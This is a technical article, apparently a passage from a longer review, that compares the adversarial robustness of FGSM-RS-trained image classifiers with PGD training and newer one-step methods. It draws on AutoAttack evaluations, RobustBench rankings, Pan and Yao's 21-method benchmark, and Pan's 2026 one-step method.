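But the verified radius is only a third of the training radius, and a network can be robust at 0.1 but vulnerable at 0.3. Wong and colleagues could not verify either network at 0.3 because the solver would have taken too long. A wider ball gives each unit a wider range of inputs, so more units can be either on or off, and each of these needs its own variable b. With n such units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. A solver can discard most without checking each one, but the problem still soon becomes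 too large. Datasets with larger images also need networks with more units, so Wong and colleagues could not verify their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks at all.

Other networks can be verified at a radius of 0.3 if they are trained to make proofs easier. Croce and Hein cite one such MNIST network with a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at that radius. The FGSM-RS network's accuracy at the same radius is lower, even under PGD.

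### Why AutoAttack finds more adversarial examples

For CIFAR-10, the best available check is a stronger attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the FGSM-RS network that Wong and colleagues released. The network classified 43.21% of the attacked images correctly, compared with the published 46.06% under PGD-50-10. The results of AutoAttack's separate attacks help explain the drop. One of these attacks is Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

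| Attack on the released FGSM-RS network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 45.90% |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss, no target class | 46.64% |
| Auto-PGD, scale-free loss, each wrong class in turn | 43.22% |
| FAB, each wrong class in turn | 43.74% |
| Square Attack | 53.32% |
| AutoAttack | 43.21% |

Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss does hardly better than PGD-50-10, so a poor step size was not the problem. Nearly all of the drop comes from aiming at each wrong class separately. An attack without a target tends to push the image towards whichever wrong class is currently closest, and it can get stuck even though another class is within reach. The targeted version of Auto-PGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes. For a target class t, it maximises

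$$-\,\frac{s_y - s_t}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(s_{(3)}+s_{(4)}\big)},$$

where s_y is the score of the correct class, s_t is the score of the target, and s₍₁₎, s₍₃₎ and s₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the target. Dividing by a difference between scores makes the loss independent of their scale.

AutoAttack also counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. This lowers measured accuracy when the attacks succeed on different images, but on the FGSM-RS network the drop was only 0.01 points.

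Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the FGSM-RS network's accuracy about 10 points higher than the targeted attacks did. If the network's gradients were misleading, Square Attack would probably have lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks. It did so on another CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, which kept 79.28% accuracy under FAB and 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 20.44% under Square Attack. The FGSM-RS result is therefore good evidence that the network's robustness on CIFAR-10 does not come from gradient masking.

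The MNIST results at ε = 0.3 are less favourable. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of an FGSM-RS network from the published 88.77% to 82.93%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 83.07%, while the best gradient-based attack lowered it only to 86.34%. Gradient-based attacks generally perform poorly on MNIST, since Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But that network kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, 5.6 points more than the FGSM-RS network.

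So the two methods may be equally robust at a radius of 0.1 but not at 0.3, the radius of the training attack. The comparison is not exact, because the networks came from different groups. The FGSM-RS network that Croce and Hein tested is probably not the one in the original paper, since its clean accuracy was 98.50% rather than 99.20%.

### The drop for PGD-trained networks

A lower score under AutoAttack would count against FGSM-RS in particular only if PGD-trained networks lost less. Croce and Hein tested several CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255:

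| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, Wong and colleagues | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.21% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| PGD with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% |
| "Free", Shafahi and colleagues | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.47% |

FGSM-RS scored 2.9 points below its published accuracy, and the two PGD-trained networks scored 3.0 and 4.6 points below theirs. These drops partly depend on how thorough each original test was. Comparing AutoAttack with Auto-PGD avoids this problem, because both results come from the same tests. AutoAttack accuracy was 2.7 points lower than Auto-PGD accuracy for FGSM-RS, and 0.7 and 3.6 points lower for the PGD-trained networks. PGD tests therefore don't seem to overstate the robustness of FGSM-RS more than that of PGD-trained networks.

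The public leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gives the same figures for FGSM-RS, 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy. The two projects shared their leaderboards, so this is not a second independent test. In late 2020, FGSM-RS was 31st of 46 entries on the CIFAR-10 list, and the leading entry had 65.87% robust accuracy.

FGSM-RS ranked low partly because its network was small. Most of the higher entries used much wider or deeper networks, and some trained on extra images. FGSM-RS had the highest robust accuracy of the entries with an 18-layer ResNet, and its accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of the far wider network of Mądry and colleagues.

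AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. An attack designed for a particular defence can do better, and RobustBench accepts only certain types of network because a standard attack can be unreliable on others. But for ordinary adversarially trained networks, the remaining error is probably small. In the few cases where a paper's own attack had beaten AutoAttack, the leaderboard used the paper's figure, and the two figures differed by less than 0.1 points.

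The leaderboard tests one released network, which might be unusually good or bad. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on their own FGSM-RS networks, trained with different seeds, and found 42.80 ± 0.58% accuracy, compared with 45.10% under PGD-50-10. The AutoAttack result is close to that of the released network. Zero-start FGSM with their gradient penalty, GradAlign, had 47.58% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 44.54% under AutoAttack, so its lead over FGSM-RS shrank from 2.5 points to 1.7.

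At ε = 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy was 28.88% under PGD but 20.56% under AutoAttack. PGD accuracies at large radii may therefore be several points too high for other methods too.

The same could be true on ImageNet. Croce and Hein tested one ImageNet network that another group had trained with PGD. At a radius of 4/255, they measured 27.6% accuracy on 1,000 images, compared with the published 33.38%. An equal drop would lower FGSM-RS's published accuracy at that radius from 30.18% to about 24%.

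### FGSM-RS among 21 training methods

Pan and Yao's benchmark compares methods more fairly than the leaderboard does, because all 21 use the same network and schedule. The table compares FGSM-RS with some of its strongest one-step successors and with PGD, all using weight averaging.

The table includes four one-step methods besides N-FGSM. FGSM-RS-CS is a variant of FGSM-RS designed to make training converge more smoothly. FGSM-PGI, from Jia and colleagues, starts each attack from earlier perturbations. LIET removes label information from training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

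| Method | CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.12% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
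| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| PGD | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

FGSM-RS ranked 18th of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. More importantly, N-FGSM was 2.5 to 4.7 points more robust than FGSM-RS on the three datasets, varied less between seeds, and took almost exactly the same time and memory, so there is little reason to choose FGSM-RS over N-FGSM in this setting.

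The best one-step methods came within about half a point of PGD on all three datasets, but they needed more computation than FGSM-RS. On CIFAR-10, LIET took 37% longer than FGSM-RS, but still well under half as long as PGD. FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM-RS. NuAT was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10 but was less robust than FGSM-RS on the other two datasets.

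The benchmark's setup does not favour FGSM-RS, because it uses a long schedule and, on the CIFAR datasets, the ordinary ResNet-18 on which *SORA* found the method unreliable. However, FGSM-RS networks trained on the original short schedule also scored about 43% under AutoAttack, so a shorter run alone might not have brought the method closer to the newer ones. None of the methods ran on a six-minute schedule, so the benchmark does not show which would train the best network in that time.

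### One-step methods that look better under PGD

The choice of attack affects comparisons between newer methods more than it affects the standing of FGSM-RS. Under 50-step PGD, LIET was 1.8 points more robust than PGD training with weight averaging, but under AutoAttack LIET was 0.5 points less robust.

In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, two other one-step methods lost much more accuracy than FGSM-RS when the attack changed from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack. SSAT fell from 51.46% to 38.33%, and ELLE from 47.19 ± 8.82% to 32.46 ± 25.27%. ELLE's results over three seeds would fit two robust networks and a third that scored about 37% under PGD but only 3% under AutoAttack. If so, a network with almost no robustness can still look fairly robust to a 50-step attack. FGSM-RS fell by 5.2 points, with the same spread between seeds under both attacks, so it shows no sign of such a failure.

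### Pan's 2026 result

Pan reports a one-step method that is about as robust as PGD training with weight averaging. This is the method with two added penalties on which Pan's weight resets worked, and both penalties discourage differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan trained it under the same protocol and compared it with the published benchmark results:

| Dataset | Pan's method, AutoAttack | PGD with weight averaging, AutoAttack |
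|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.47 ± 0.11% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

A CIFAR run took about 1.05 hours, half as long as PGD training but twice as long as FGSM-RS. The method makes three forward passes per update, so its robustness comes with somewhat slower training.

The resets matter on CIFAR-10. Two of four runs without them collapsed, and the four averaged 29.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, but Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The reset threshold also matters. On one seed, resetting after a drop of 8 points gave 50.61% accuracy, while waiting for a drop of 10 points gave 7.94%. Pan also found that one collapsed run without resets still looked robust to ten-step PGD on the validation images, so a safeguard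 based on that test would miss the collapse.

The lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 is only a quarter of a point, and the comparison may slightly favour the new method. Pan chose the penalty strengths separately for each dataset and reports AutoAttack accuracy for several of the settings, apparently measured on the test images. The other methods kept their benchmark settings. Pan is also the first author of the benchmark and helped develop LIET and three other methods in it, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The code for both projects is public.

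Pan also checked whether the improvement was specific to AutoAttack by comparing the images on which each network resisted attack. Networks that had not collapsed tended to succeed and fail on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, while the correlation for collapsed networks was 0.39. The new method's networks followed the same pattern as those that had not collapsed (0.85), which makes it less likely that the method gained its accuracy by exploiting a weakness in the attack.
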